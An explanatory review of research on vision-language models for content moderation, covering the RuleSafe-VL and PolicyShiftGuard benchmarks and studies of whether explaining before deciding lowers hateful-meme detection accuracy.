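In *RuleSafe-VL*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) broke policies into small parts and tested each step from picture to verdict separately to find out where models go wrong. They collected 186 statements on nudity, dangerous behaviour and graphic injury from the public policies of platforms including Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok. They filtered and merged these down to 24, which experts split into 93 "atomic rules", the smallest conditions a reviewer can check separately.

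Of the 93 rules, 37 are content rules, which concern what a post shows or says. Another 24 are context rules, which concern its setting or audience, and 32 are justification rules, which concern its purpose. The experts also identified four types of relation between rules, with 92 relations in total. This invented policy has an example of each type.

| Rule | Type | How it works with the others |
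|---|---|---|
| The photograph shows a severe injury | Content | Breaks the policy unless an exception applies |
| The post reports news or teaches medicine | Justification | Override: cancels the ban on severe injuries |
| The post is for children | Context | Threshold: minor injuries count as severe |
| The caption tries to shock | Justification | Gating: matters only if the photograph shows an injury |
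| The post gives the patient's name | Content | Independent: breaks the policy with or without an injury |

Overrides are the most common relation (31 of the 92), and all but one connect a purpose to a ban on content, as the exception for news and teaching does here. A model can recognise both the wound and the lesson in the nursing teacher's post but still remove it if it fails to recognise that the second rule overrides the first. Exceptions also seem to matter when models disagree. Majumdar and colleagues found that when Gemma labelled a Bluesky post rude and Qwen labelled it safe, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness and Qwen more often cited the exceptions.

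A case is "decidable" if the rules it meets lead to only one verdict, and "underdetermined" if missing context could change the verdict. The image of the wound is decidable when paired with the ten-second dare but underdetermined when captioned "Tuesday", because the post could then be part of a news report, a lesson or neither. Of the benchmark's 2,166 image-text pairs, 918 are decidable and 1,248 are underdetermined.

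The benchmark has four tasks, which would look like this for the photograph of the leg.

| Task | What the model gets | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Find the rules that apply | The wound with the teacher's caption | Severe injury; teaches medicine |
| Relate the rules | The policy and its list of rules, with no post | Teaching medicine overrides the ban |
| Judge whether the evidence suffices | The wound with the caption "Tuesday" | Underdetermined |
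| Decide once the context is known | The same post, with its audience and purpose stated | Allowed if medical, forbidden if it has no purpose |

For the last task, the prompt specifies whether the audience is general or child-oriented, and whether the purpose is medical, educational, public safety or none. The possible purposes don't include news or shock, so the benchmark tests only part of the worked case.

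### Results against human experts

Lu and colleagues tested ten VLMs and compared the results with those of two trained experts, who judged 450 of the cases. The first three scores in the table are macro-F1 on a scale from 0 to 100. The last is the percentage of cases that a model judged correctly under every combination of audience and purpose the researchers supplied.

| Task | Best model | Its score | Experts |
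|---|---|---|---|
| Find the rules | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.3 | 91.2 |
| Relate the rules | Gemini 3.1 | 64.8 | 86.7 |
| Judge whether the evidence suffices | Qwen3-VL (4B) | 64.5 | 88.9 |
| Resolve all versions of a case | Qwen3-VL (8B) | 35.4% | 84.2% |

The models were much better at finding rules in the policies on nudity and dangerous behaviour than in those on injuries. Claude scored 78.5 on nudity and 80.9 on dangerous behaviour, but no model reached 50 on injuries, the category that would include the photograph of the leg. Lu and colleagues suggest that injuries call for finer distinctions, such as how severe a wound is and how the post presents it. A model can also fail before it gets to the rules. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found in *When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged* that models can miss harmful content that people readily recognise in an image.

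Part of the gap between models and experts may come from the instructions. The prompt told models that a rule applies if the post is "relevant to" its conditions, while the experts' worksheet asked whether the post satisfied the rule. A model could reasonably consider the teaching exception relevant to any photograph of a wound, even one posted to shock people.

### Recognising content without relating rules

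The difference between recognising content and applying rules is clearest in LLaVAGuard, a VLM fine-tuned to screen images for unsafe content. The table compares it with Claude and with a general-purpose model of its size.

| Model | Content rules | Context rules | Justification rules | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.8 | 71.9 | 67.4 | 63.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 62.4 | 59.7 | 41.7 | 25.6 |
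| LLaVAGuard (7B) | 83.7 | 57.2 | 35.9 | 4.7 |

LLaVAGuard ranked first on content rules, slightly ahead of Claude, but near the bottom on relations. It would probably detect the wound in all three posts, but would have trouble identifying each post's purpose and how that purpose changes the verdict. Llama Guard's difficulty with Bluesky's policy, described earlier, may have a similar cause.

Lu and colleagues conclude that safety training can improve recognition while weakening reasoning about policies, or at least failing to preserve it. The comparison can't show which, because it compares LLaVAGuard with another model of the same size instead of its own base model. The relation task also contains no image, so it is far from LLaVAGuard's intended use.

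The wording of the relation task may have lowered some scores too. The prompt defined a relation as the way one rule affects another, but it also required models to list independent rules, which don't affect each other. Six of the ten models scored zero on independent relations, perhaps because they applied the definition literally. The wording can't explain why LLaVAGuard also scored zero on overrides and thresholds.

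### Knowing when the evidence is not enough

A moderation system that recognises an underdetermined case can defer its verdict until a person or another system supplies the missing facts. About half the cases in this part of the test were underdetermined, so random guessing would score roughly 50, and calling every case decidable would score about 33. The percentages below are averages over the three policy families.

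| Model | Decidable cases recognised | Underdetermined cases recognised | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 91% | 8% | 38.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81% | 25% | 51.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77% | 43% | 58.6 |
| Qwen3-VL (4B) | 53% | 78% | 64.5 |
| InternVL3.5 (8B) | 36% | 91% | 60.1 |

The three commercial models usually treated a case as decidable even when it wasn't. InternVL, by contrast, asked for more context in most cases that didn't need any. Qwen3-VL had the highest score because its errors were more evenly balanced, but it still asked for more context in nearly half of the decidable cases.

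That could be expensive on a real platform. If 100 of 10,000 posts lacked decisive context, then at the rates in the table Qwen3-VL would send 78 of them to reviewers, along with about 4,700 posts that needed no further context. Gemini would send only 8 of the 100 and about 890 others. In practice, both would probably send fewer unnecessary posts, because most everyday posts are easier to judge than cases built around exceptions.

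Lu and colleagues also showed the models the text and the picture separately. In 22% of cases, the text, the picture and the pair were each insufficient for a decision. GPT-5.4 was right on only 10.6% of these cases and Claude on 7.4%, compared with 55.3% for InternVL. Claude's figure is probably so far below the 43% in the table because a case counted as right only if the model answered correctly on all three versions. Random guessing between two answers would then score 12.5%, so the two commercial models were still strongly inclined to decide without enough context.

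GPT-5.4 scored higher with the text alone (68.0) than with text and picture together (51.7), and so did Claude (66.1 and 58.6). The researchers think models rely heavily on cues in the text. But a case may be decidable only with the picture, so the two scores may measure different tasks and don't prove that the picture made the models worse.

Whether a moderator can decide a case without further context also depends on how the platform writes its policy. YouTube makes an educational exception for graphic violence only if the video or audio itself contains the explanation. If a clip of a violent robbery contains none, the exception doesn't apply and a moderator can decide at once. Meta has rules that nobody can apply from the post alone. For example, it removes footage of a violent death if a relative asks and a source such as a police record or media report confirms the death.

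Vague rules cause a different kind of uncertainty, which a platform can reduce by adding detail. In O'Herlihy and Català's study, the auditor judged 37,286 decisions from the Reddit community AskReddit against shorter and longer versions of the same rules. With only the rules' titles, it found that the rules could also support the opposite decision in 18.2% of cases. With the full text, including exceptions and examples, that share fell to 7.4%. O'Herlihy and Català propose automating decisions only in communities where the rules are clear and usually support the model's decisions, and sending the rest to people. This would have automated 79% of the decisions in their data. More detailed rules would not help with the photograph captioned "Tuesday", because they would not show why someone posted it.

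A reviewer who receives a deferred case also needs to know what to look for. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) tests VLMs on questions that an image can't answer, and separately scores whether a model declines to answer and whether it names the missing evidence. RuleSafe-VL asks for a short reason but scores only the choice between "decidable" and "underdetermined".

### Supplying the rules or asking for reasoning

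The researchers tried two ways of improving these judgements. One was to add the atomic rules and their relations to the prompt, which already contained the policy. This raised InternVL's score from 60.1 to 65.5 and Claude's from 58.6 to 61.9, but lowered GPT-5.4's from 51.7 to 47.8. Most of the other models gained between one and three points.

Detailed rules helped much more on Bluesky, probably because they contained exceptions that the label definitions left out. In RuleSafe-VL, the model already had the whole policy, and the addition only divided it into parts. Lu and colleagues didn't test asking about each condition in a separate step.

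The other prompt told the model to consider whether the policy contained several conditions and whether they affected one another. Claude's score fell to 54.2, Gemini's rose by two points, and the rest changed by less than two. This was a weak test of reasoning, because the prompt asked for only a short record with the answer before the reason, so a model could reason before answering only if it did so internally.

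*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) reports a related result from text-only tests of older models. The tests used posts containing slurs that some members of the targeted groups use among themselves as a sign of pride or friendship. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use changed the models' justifications more than their verdicts. Such posts often don't show who is speaking or to whom, and definitions can't supply that information.

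### Using context once it is supplied

In the final task, the prompt states the audience and purpose, so the model only has to apply the policy. Claude scored highest of the models on single verdicts, with a macro-F1 of 67.1, compared with 91.5 for the experts. A stricter measure counts a case as right only if the model judges every version of it correctly.

| Model | Permitted posts judged correctly | Forbidden posts judged correctly | All versions correct |
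|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL (8B) | 39.5% | 93.9% | 35.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.1% | 71.4% | 34.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.0% | 69.2% | 30.0% |
| InternVL3.5 (8B) | 22.4% | 99.5% | 23.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 5.2% | 99.9% | 6.0% |

The strict measure makes the gap between models and experts look larger. If a case has two versions and errors are independent, someone who judges each version correctly 90% of the time gets both right 81% of the time. At 60% accuracy, this falls to 36%. The last column therefore shows much the same weakness as the single verdicts, in a form that matters to platforms that want to treat the same picture consistently.

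Qwen3-VL has the highest score on this measure, but it wrongly rejected about 60% of the permitted posts. It was right on 90% of versions with no stated purpose but only 37% of those with an educational purpose. Claude's rates were 72% and 65%. Qwen3-VL would therefore usually remove the photograph with the ten-second dare, but it would often remove a lesson too, even when the educational purpose is stated in the prompt.

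The results for medical purposes were also poor, at 46% for Claude and 26% for Qwen3-VL. These figures are much less certain because only 37 versions had a medical purpose, and eight of those concerned injuries.

### Limits of the constructed cases

RuleSafe-VL covers three policy families and leaves out areas such as hate speech and harassment. The researchers assembled its images and texts to fit particular combinations of rules, so the error rates don't show how often the models would fail on a platform's ordinary traffic. The researchers also left out account histories and other private information that a real reviewer may see.

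The small differences between models are uncertain too. The published percentages for resolving all versions suggest that most models' scores are based on about 270 cases, so Qwen3-VL's lead over Claude is about two cases. Claude may also have had a slight advantage in three of the four tasks, all except relating the rules, because the researchers used GPT-5.5 and a Claude 4.6 model to suggest labels for those three. Experts then reviewed every case where the two models' suggestions differed and audited 300 of the others.

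OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have released newer models since these tests, so the scores are a poor guide to the best current systems. The gap between recognising content and applying a policy is less likely to be specific to this benchmark, because another team found it with different pictures and policies.

### The same picture under different policies

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 265 images with different policies, using about eight prompts per image. The policies cover settings such as social media, medical education, journalism and family protection. For example, a medical policy might permit nudity that a family policy forbids. The policy shift score measures how well a model handles images for which the correct verdict changes with the policy.

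| Model | F1 | Policy shift score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (3B) | 61.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard (7B) | 76.9 | 72.1 |

The small Qwen model had a higher F1 than GPT-5.4, although it almost never followed a change of policy. Its accuracy was 51%, about the same as guessing, so it probably got the higher F1 by flagging most pictures. Anyone who compared the two models by F1 alone would choose the wrong one.

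PolicyShiftGuard is the researchers' own model, which they fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-VL (7B). The original model had a policy shift score of 4.8. Much of the training used pairs of prompts with the same picture, one with a policy that forbids it and one with a policy that permits it. Part of the training loss was:

pair loss = max(0, m − (s₁ − s₂))

Here s₁ is the model's score for "unsafe" under the policy that forbids the picture, s₂ is its score under the policy that permits it, and m is the minimum gap the researchers want between them. If m is 0.5, a model that scores the photograph of the leg 0.8 under both policies has a loss of 0.5. If its score under the permissive policy falls to 0.1, the gap is 0.7 and the loss is zero. A model can't reduce this loss by reacting to the wound alone, because the wound is the same in both prompts.

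The 7B model still had a policy shift score of 70.4 on policies that the researchers had kept out of training. A 3B version dropped from 79.0 on familiar kinds of policy to 50.5 on the new ones, so the smaller model generalised much less well. The same team designed the training and test policies in one format, so a platform's own rules would probably be harder to follow.

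## Explaining before deciding, and its effect on accuracy

In direct detection, the model gives only a verdict, so a reviewer who receives a post flagged "unsafe" has to work out alone what the problem is. In explain-then-detect, the model writes an explanation before giving its verdict. On hateful memes, explaining first has usually made fine-tuned models less accurate, even though working through a case might seem likely to improve the verdict.

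### How an explanation steers the verdict

An explanation that a VLM has already written becomes part of the input for its verdict:

P(explanation, verdict | post) = P(explanation | post) × P(verdict | explanation, post)

In an example with invented numbers, a model shown the skunk meme from the Hateful Memes paper has a 60% chance of writing that the meme insults someone and a 40% chance of writing that it is a joke about animals. It answers "hateful" 95% of the time after the first explanation and 5% of the time after the second. If the model samples its explanations at random, it will flag the meme 59% of the time (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05). A model that gave "hateful" the same 59% probability but answered directly, always choosing the more probable verdict, would flag the meme every time.

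Mei and colleagues give a real example in their October 2025 work on ExPO-HM, a system for explaining hateful memes. The meme shows a woman with the words "this sandwich maker doubles as an ironing board". One comparison model generated an explanation that this was a humorous remark about a kitchen appliance, and classified the meme as benign. The verdict follows from the explanation, but the explanation takes the words literally and misses the insult.

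Human raters found that this model's verdicts followed from its explanations 96% of the time, but about a quarter of its verdicts on Hateful Memes were wrong. Most of the wrong verdicts probably came with matching wrong explanations. That doesn't prove the explanations caused the errors, since a model may lean towards a verdict before it writes anything.

Training can add another problem because ordinary fine-tuning gives every token in the target text the same weight, as Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection*. If an explanation has 60 tokens and the verdict has one, the verdict makes up less than 2% of what the model learns to reproduce. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Before You Judge*, likewise blame interference between learning to explain and learning to decide.

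### What explaining costs

Mei and colleagues compared direct detection with explain-then-detect on Hateful Memes, the misogyny dataset MAMI and PrideMM, which has LGBTQ+ themes. They used the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL. The table shows macro-F1 on a scale from 0 to 100, with direct detection first.

| Model | Training | Hateful Memes | MAMI | PrideMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
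| 7B | None | 59.8 → 65.9 | 63.4 → 63.9 | 65.2 → 59.4 |
| 7B | Fine-tuned | 75.0 → 74.5 | 78.1 → 72.8 | 75.6 → 68.3 |
| 3B | None | 53.1 → 52.5 | 61.1 → 58.7 | 58.6 → 52.6 |
| 3B | Fine-tuned | 71.9 → 62.3 | 77.9 → 69.2 | 74.3 → 63.2 |

Every fine-tuned model did worse when it explained first, though the 7B model's half-point drop on Hateful Memes amounts to about five memes in a test set of 1,000 and could easily be chance. Without fine-tuning, explaining first raised the 7B model's score on Hateful Memes by six points and lowered it on PrideMM by about as much.

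The fine-tuned rows need careful interpretation because the researchers fine-tuned these models on labels alone and told them to explain first only during testing, which they hadn't been trained to do. Fine-tuning models on explanations that had led to correct verdicts worked even less well.

Xu and colleagues ran a more direct test on the same datasets and models. They fine-tuned one version on labels alone and another on explanations written by GPT-4o, followed by labels. The version that explained first scored lower on all three datasets at both model sizes. For the 7B model, macro-F1 fell from 75.2 to 70.9 on Hateful Memes, from 78.4 to 74.3 on MAMI and from 77.7 to 76.5 on PrideMM.

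In both studies, explaining before deciding reduced accuracy more for the smaller model. The average drop was 9.8 points for the 3B model and 4.4 for the 7B model in Mei and colleagues' tests, and 7.3 and 3.2 points in Xu and colleagues'. For the 7B model, Mei and colleagues found the largest drop on PrideMM and almost none on Hateful Memes, while Xu and colleagues found nearly the reverse. The way the model learned to explain seems to matter at least as much as the kind of content, so a platform can't use either study's table to predict the drop for its own content.

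### Why fine-tuning creates the gap

Models not trained for the task often perform better when they reason before deciding. Kmainasi and colleagues tested nine such models on Hateful Memes and on ArMeme, a set of Arabic memes to be classified as propaganda, not propaganda, "not a meme" or "other". Prompting for step-by-step reasoning raised macro-F1 for seven of the nine models on each dataset. The average gain was 2 points on Hateful Memes and 8 on ArMeme.

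Some of the ArMeme gain came from models that had barely performed the task without the reasoning prompt. Llama 3.2, for example, had labeled about 95% of the images "not a meme" and was right 7% of the time. GPT-4.1, the best model on ArMeme without the prompt, got worse with it.

Fine-tuning on labels helps more when the model answers directly than when it explains first. On Hateful Memes, it raised the 7B model's score by 15 points with direct answers and by 9 with explanations first. Direct answers gained more for both model sizes on all three of Mei and colleagues' datasets. So explaining first does worse mostly because it benefits less from training, and better training might remove this disadvantage.

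Model size alone doesn't ensure higher accuracy. LOREHM, which has a 34-billion-parameter VLM look up similar memes and reflect on its answers, scored 65.6 on Hateful Memes. U-CoT+, which turns the meme into text and has a 14-billion-parameter language model reason about it with human guidance, scored 72.4. Using direct detection, the fine-tuned 7B model beat both. On MAMI, however, U-CoT+ scored 79.9, nearly two points higher than the fine-tuned model.

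### Teaching the policy before the explanation

ExPO-HM trains a model roughly as a company might train a new moderator, by teaching the rules before giving practice cases. A person first turns the dataset's annotation guidelines into a short policy manual. For Hateful Memes, the manual defines seven kinds of attack, such as dehumanising a group, mocking it or calling for its exclusion. It also defines five kinds of target: religion, race, sex, nationality and disability.

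The researchers then fine-tune the VLM with the manual in the prompt. Given a meme that shows a wheelchair and calls its user a vegetable, the model should learn to answer "dehumanizing" when asked about the attack and "disability" when asked about the target. The model doesn't write explanations at this stage.

In later stages the prompts list the categories without their definitions, so the model has to rely on the definitions it learned earlier. A platform that changed its definition of an attack would probably have to retrain the model. This loses much of the flexibility of a VLM that is given its policy in the prompt.

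### Practising explanations with reinforcement learning

In the next stage, the model writes its own explanations and learns from the results. The researchers use a method called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. For each meme, the model writes several explanations, each followed by a verdict. A program gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the attempts with above-average rewards more probable and the others less so. The size of the push depends on the attempt's advantage:

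advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model makes four attempts at a meme. Each earns one point for following the required format, and the three with the right verdict earn another. The rewards are 2, 2, 2 and 1, with an average of 1.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The right attempts get an advantage of about +0.6 and the wrong one gets about −1.7. If all four attempts are right or all are wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that meme.

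Rewarding a model for the right yes-or-no verdict is a weak way to teach it to explain well. A model that guesses will be right about half the time, and the reward then reinforces whatever explanation came before the lucky guess. It is much less likely to guess the right kind of attack. The researchers therefore use only questions about attacks and targets for the first half of the training steps, and mix them equally with yes-or-no questions for the second half. The model gets partial credit for finding some of the right categories and loses credit for naming too many.

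This order also affected how much the model wrote. Its explanations for yes-or-no questions averaged 52 tokens, compared with 28 after ordinary GRPO.

### Rewarding decisive explanations

The last part of the training uses conditional decision entropy, which measures how undecided the model still is after writing an explanation. For a post x, an explanation e and possible verdicts d, it is:

H(d | e, x) = −Σ P(d | e, x) × log P(d | e, x)

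With two possible verdicts and logarithms to base 2, this becomes:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Here p is the probability of one of the verdicts. The entropy is 0 if the model is certain and 1 if it is split evenly. Training adds a small bonus or penalty that depends on the entropy and whether the verdict is right.

| Probability of the chosen verdict | Entropy | Added if right | Added if wrong |
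|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.08 | +0.20 | −0.05 |
| 95% | 0.29 | +0.11 | +0.09 |
| 60% | 0.97 | 0 | +0.20 |

A correct verdict gets the full bonus if the entropy is at most 0.1, or a probability of about 98.7% or more. The bonus shrinks as entropy rises, reaching zero at 0.5, or a probability of 89%. For a wrong verdict, the reward increases with the model's uncertainty, and a confident error incurs a small penalty.

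Although an unsure model gets some reward for being wrong, it can't gain by erring on purpose, because any right verdict earns more than any wrong one. Including the points for format and accuracy, a confident right verdict earns 2.20, an unsure right one 2.00, an unsure wrong one 1.20 and a confident wrong one 0.95.

Low entropy doesn't guarantee a good explanation. A model that wrote only "this is plainly hateful" would have low entropy in its verdict without having given a reason for it. Mei and colleagues defend the measure by comparing it with scores from GPT-4o mini, which rated how well explanations matched ones written by people. Across 60 training runs, lower entropy was associated with better ratings (a correlation of −0.78). But this compares whole models, and better-trained models are likely to do well on both measures, so it doesn't show that entropy can identify the better of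 two explanations for the same meme.

### How well ExPO-HM decides and explains

The 7B version of ExPO-HM scored 81.1 on Hateful Memes, 82.3 on MAMI and 78.7 on PrideMM, well above the same model fine-tuned for direct detection. It also scored slightly higher than RA-HMD, the direct detector described earlier that uses a vote among similar memes, which scored 80.2, 81.0 and 77.8. The lead on Hateful Memes is about nine memes in 1,000, so the two perform about equally.

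The 3B version scored 74.7 on Hateful Memes, compared with 71.9 for direct detection. The training turned the model's loss of almost ten points into a gain of nearly three.

The researchers added the parts of the method one at a time to see what each contributed. The table shows results for the 7B model on Hateful Memes, starting from ordinary GRPO. The explanation score is GPT-4o mini's rating out of 10.

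| Training | Hateful or not | Kind of attack | Explanation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 74.5 | 61.2 | 5.2 |
| With the policy manual | 75.8 | 70.8 | 5.6 |
| With attacks and targets first | 78.4 | 74.3 | 5.8 |
| With the entropy reward | 81.1 | 75.6 | 6.2 |

The manual did most to help the model name the attack but hardly changed its yes-or-no verdicts, which improved more in the last two steps. Each of those gains is under three points, so the evidence for the whole method is much stronger than the evidence for any one part.

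The training before reinforcement learning also affected the final score. When the researchers first fine-tuned the model on yes-or-no labels, the full reinforcement stage left the score at 73.5, about where it had been. Starting with human-written explanations led to 79.2, and starting with the manual led to 81.1. A model trained only on yes-or-no labels apparently learns too little about what makes a meme hateful for reinforcement learning to build on.

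#### Confidence

ExPO-HM's confidence matches its accuracy better than ordinary GRPO's does, but the match is still poor. The researchers measured it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between 1 and the probability a model assigns to the correct verdict. Lower is better, and a model that always assigned 50% would score 0.25. The 3B model scored 0.441 with ordinary GRPO and 0.283 with ExPO-HM, still worse than that baseline. The 7B model scored 0.287 with ordinary GRPO and 0.214 with ExPO-HM.

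The entropy figures show the same weakness. ExPO-HM's average entropy on a validation set was 0.019 for right verdicts and 0.048 for wrong ones. The researchers consider this a clear separation, and ordinary GRPO did worse because it was slightly more certain when it was wrong. But an entropy of 0.048 corresponds to a probability above 99%, so ExPO-HM is usually almost certain even when it is wrong. A platform would struggle to use such scores to choose posts for human review. Liu and colleagues had similar trouble at Meta with models that reasoned before deciding.

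#### Ratings from people

Three people rated each explanation from 0 to 4 for how well it helped them understand why a meme was hateful or benign. The average rose from 1.6 with ordinary GRPO to 2.2 with ExPO-HM. A 2 means a moderator could use the explanation only after major edits. The raters also found that every ExPO-HM verdict followed from its explanation.

A model can reach the right verdict and still give a strange reason for it. ExPO-HM correctly classified a meme that labels a picture of dogs "a group of men" as hateful, but its explanation said in part that the meme was prejudiced against animals.

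The scores GPT-4o mini gave to explanations partly measure accuracy. It compared each explanation with a human-written one, and these cover only hateful memes, so a model that calls one of those memes benign can hardly explain it well. In a reworded version of the instructions, which gave nearly the same results, the researchers capped the score for such errors at 2 out of 10. ExPO-HM would therefore get a higher average just by recognising more hateful memes. The scores also do not measure how well it explains why a harmless meme is harmless.

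### Does better training remove the cost?

ExPO-HM shows that a model can explain first and still beat a simple direct detector. The direct detector learned only from labels, while ExPO-HM also had definitions and reinforcement learning, which took about four hours on eight H100 chips. Mei and colleagues didn't give a direct detector the same advantages, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of explaining.

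The results of Xu and colleagues suggest that this matters. Their system, ProKDA, also learns from explanations but separates that from learning to decide. First, GPT-4o sees each training meme with its correct label and target and writes one or two search queries for Wikipedia. Using what the search returns, it then describes what the words convey, what the picture conveys and what they mean together. Training has three stages:

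1. The VLM learns to produce this background knowledge along with the label.
2. It learns to give only a yes-or-no verdict.
3. It practises again on the memes it was least sure about, learning to prefer the right label to the wrong one. For the 7B model, these are memes on which its more probable verdict had a probability below 60%.

The table compares systems built on the 7B model.

| System | Explains before deciding | Hateful Memes | MAMI | PrideMM |
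|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on labels | No | 75.0 | 78.1 | 75.6 |
| RA-HMD | No | 80.2 | 81.0 | 77.8 |
| ExPO-HM | Yes | 81.1 | 82.3 | 78.7 |
| ProKDA | No | 83.4 | 83.1 | 80.3 |

ProKDA has the highest scores, but its test prompt allows only a yes or no answer, with no explanation first. Its results show that explanations can be useful for training a detector that answers directly, but not whether a model can write an explanation before each verdict without losing accuracy.

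When Xu and colleagues left out the background knowledge, so that the model never saw an explanation, it still scored 80.3 on Hateful Memes, within a point of ExPO-HM. Extra training on difficult memes therefore helped a direct detector about as much as ExPO-HM's whole method helped a model that explains. Explaining makes almost no difference compared with the better direct detectors, although it seems to bring a gain of six points over the direct detector that scored 75.0.

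ProKDA's first stage provides another estimate of how much explaining first lowers the score. After learning the background knowledge and labels, the 7B model scored 74.6 with the yes-or-no prompt. Xu and colleagues also trained a version on the same kind of material but tested it with the explanation first, and it scored 70.9. The format of the training text also differed, so not all of this gap comes from explaining.

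Raters did find ProKDA's explanations much better than those of the untrained model. On a scale from 1 to 5, average soundness rose from 2.1 to 3.7 and average persuasiveness from 2.4 to 4.1. A platform that wanted both the best verdict and an explanation would have to ask for them separately, and the two might then disagree.

Both systems fail on some memes. One meme mocks people with intellectual disabilities by putting the text "potato is my favorite color of the alphabet" over a picture of a person. ExPO-HM explained it as a joke about liking the letter P, and ProKDA also missed the insult. Training a model to explain memes doesn't help much if it never makes the connection the insult depends on.

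### Arguing both sides

Having the model explain both possible verdicts can also keep one bad explanation from determining the outcome. In *EVL-MCoT*, Yang, Wang and Zhang (2026) had a VLM write three explanations of why a meme is hateful and three of why it is benign. A separate classifier then compared the explanations with the picture and chose the verdict whose explanations fitted it better.

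This system was right on 75.9% of the Hateful Memes test set. With only one explanation for each side, accuracy fell to 69.2%, so the extra arguments evidently helped. The researchers didn't test the classifier without explanations, so their results can't show how much explaining raises or lowers accuracy. They also didn't compare the system with RA-HMD or ExPO-HM, both of which did better on this dataset.

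Because of its prompt, the model writes an argument for "hateful" about every meme, including the harmless ones. Reviewers therefore cannot treat a fluent argument as a sign that a meme is hateful.

### A private draft and a public explanation

The model from Kmainasi and colleagues writes private reasoning, then a verdict, and then a short explanation for the reader. The private reasoning can influence the verdict, but the explanation can't because it comes afterwards.

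The model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, was first trained on reasoning that GPT-4.1 had written with access to the correct labels. It was then trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The largest rewards were for the correct label and the correct format, with smaller ones for an explanation of about 100 words and for similarity to a reference explanation.

During this training, the model wrote less and less private reasoning, especially on ArMeme, while its reward kept rising. The reward did little to encourage long reasoning when a shorter answer did as well. The researchers stopped this decline by also rewarding reasoning that met a minimum length. On ArMeme, this raised macro-F1 from 57.7 to 59.7 but slightly lowered accuracy, from 72.9% to 72.6%.

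The table compares the finished system with the best fine-tuned classifier that gave no explanation, and with MemeIntel, the group's earlier system that gave explanations. For ArMeme, the finished system received extra training on unlabelled memes.

| System | Hateful Memes, accuracy | Hateful Memes, macro-F1 | ArMeme, accuracy | ArMeme, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemeIntel | 79.9% | 79 | 72.1% | 53.6 |
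| Classifier without explanations | 78.0% | 77 | 76.6% | 59.4 |
| New system with reasoning | 82.0% | 80 | 72.8% | 61.2 |

On Hateful Memes, the new system did better on both accuracy and macro-F1, which gives rare classes as much weight as common ones. On ArMeme, it was almost four points less accurate than the classifier but had a slightly higher macro-F1. That macro-F1 lead is unreliable because two of the four classes have fewer than 60 test memes each. The system also found only 42% of the propaganda memes, which a moderator would care about most.

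These results don't show whether explaining before deciding lowers accuracy. The classifier was trained only on labels, while the explaining model was also trained on GPT-4.1's reasoning and with reinforcement learning. The 82.0% also can't be compared with ExPO-HM's 81.1, because the two groups used different test sets from the Hateful Memes project. The first has 2,000 memes, of which 750 are hateful, and the second has 1,000, of which half are hateful.

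### Explaining verdicts on advertisements

Hateful memes may be an unusually hard case for explanations because much of their meaning is unstated. In *BLM-Guard*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried explain-then-detect on short video advertisements at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. An advertisement might show a product truthfully but include a false spoken promise about it, so the model has to compare the pictures with the speech.

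To create training examples, the researchers picked three important frames from each video and added a transcript of the speech. A 78-billion-parameter VLM then described the advertisement, looked for possible violations and their causes, and gave a verdict. The researchers fine-tuned the 7B version of Qwen2.5-VL on these examples, then trained it further with a form of GRPO. One reward was for naming the right kind of risk and violation. Another came from a second model, which used the correct labels and the platform's guidelines to judge whether the reasoning was sound.

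The table shows how the results changed with training. In the second column, an answer counts as correct only if both the risk and the violation are right. GPT-4o scored the reasoning from 0 to 1.

| Training | Risk and violation both right | F1 for risky advertisements | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 65% | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Reasoning only | 61% | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Both | 77% | 0.81 | 0.76 |
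| Both, guided by keywords from the rules | 78% | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| With a reward for right answers | 80% | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| With a reward for sound reasoning | 91% | 0.97 | 0.85 |

Here the model that learned both reasoning and answers beat the one that learned answers alone, which seems to be the reverse of the result with memes. But the answers-only model also has a reasoning score, so it evidently had to write some reasoning in the test. Like the fine-tuned models in Mei and colleagues' table, it was tested on something it hadn't been trained to do. Yang and colleagues report no model that was both trained and tested on answering directly.

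The reward for sound reasoning brought a larger gain than any single step in ExPO-HM's training, so it is worth trying elsewhere. The figures need checking, though, because the main results list two different recall values for risky advertisements (0.92 and 0.58 for the untrained 7B model). The company that built the system also supplied the advertisements and the list of violations.

### What remains untested outside memes

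These studies don't show how much explaining first reduces accuracy on ordinary posts, nudity, graphic injuries or videos that aren't advertisements. The loss could be smaller where the violation is obvious, because the explanation is less likely to go wrong. Explaining first could even improve accuracy where the verdict depends on an exception, if writing down the purpose of a post helps the model apply the right rule. RuleSafe-VL doesn't test this, because its prompt requested the answer before the reason.

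Kmainasi and colleagues found that reasoning helped untrained models on Hateful Memes mainly because they missed fewer hateful memes. If the models did this by flagging more memes overall, hateful or not, the gain might not carry over to a platform, where violations are much rarer.

A fair test would train two copies of a model with the same labels, policy and amount of reinforcement learning. One copy would explain before deciding and the other would decide immediately. Both would judge a random sample of a platform's posts.

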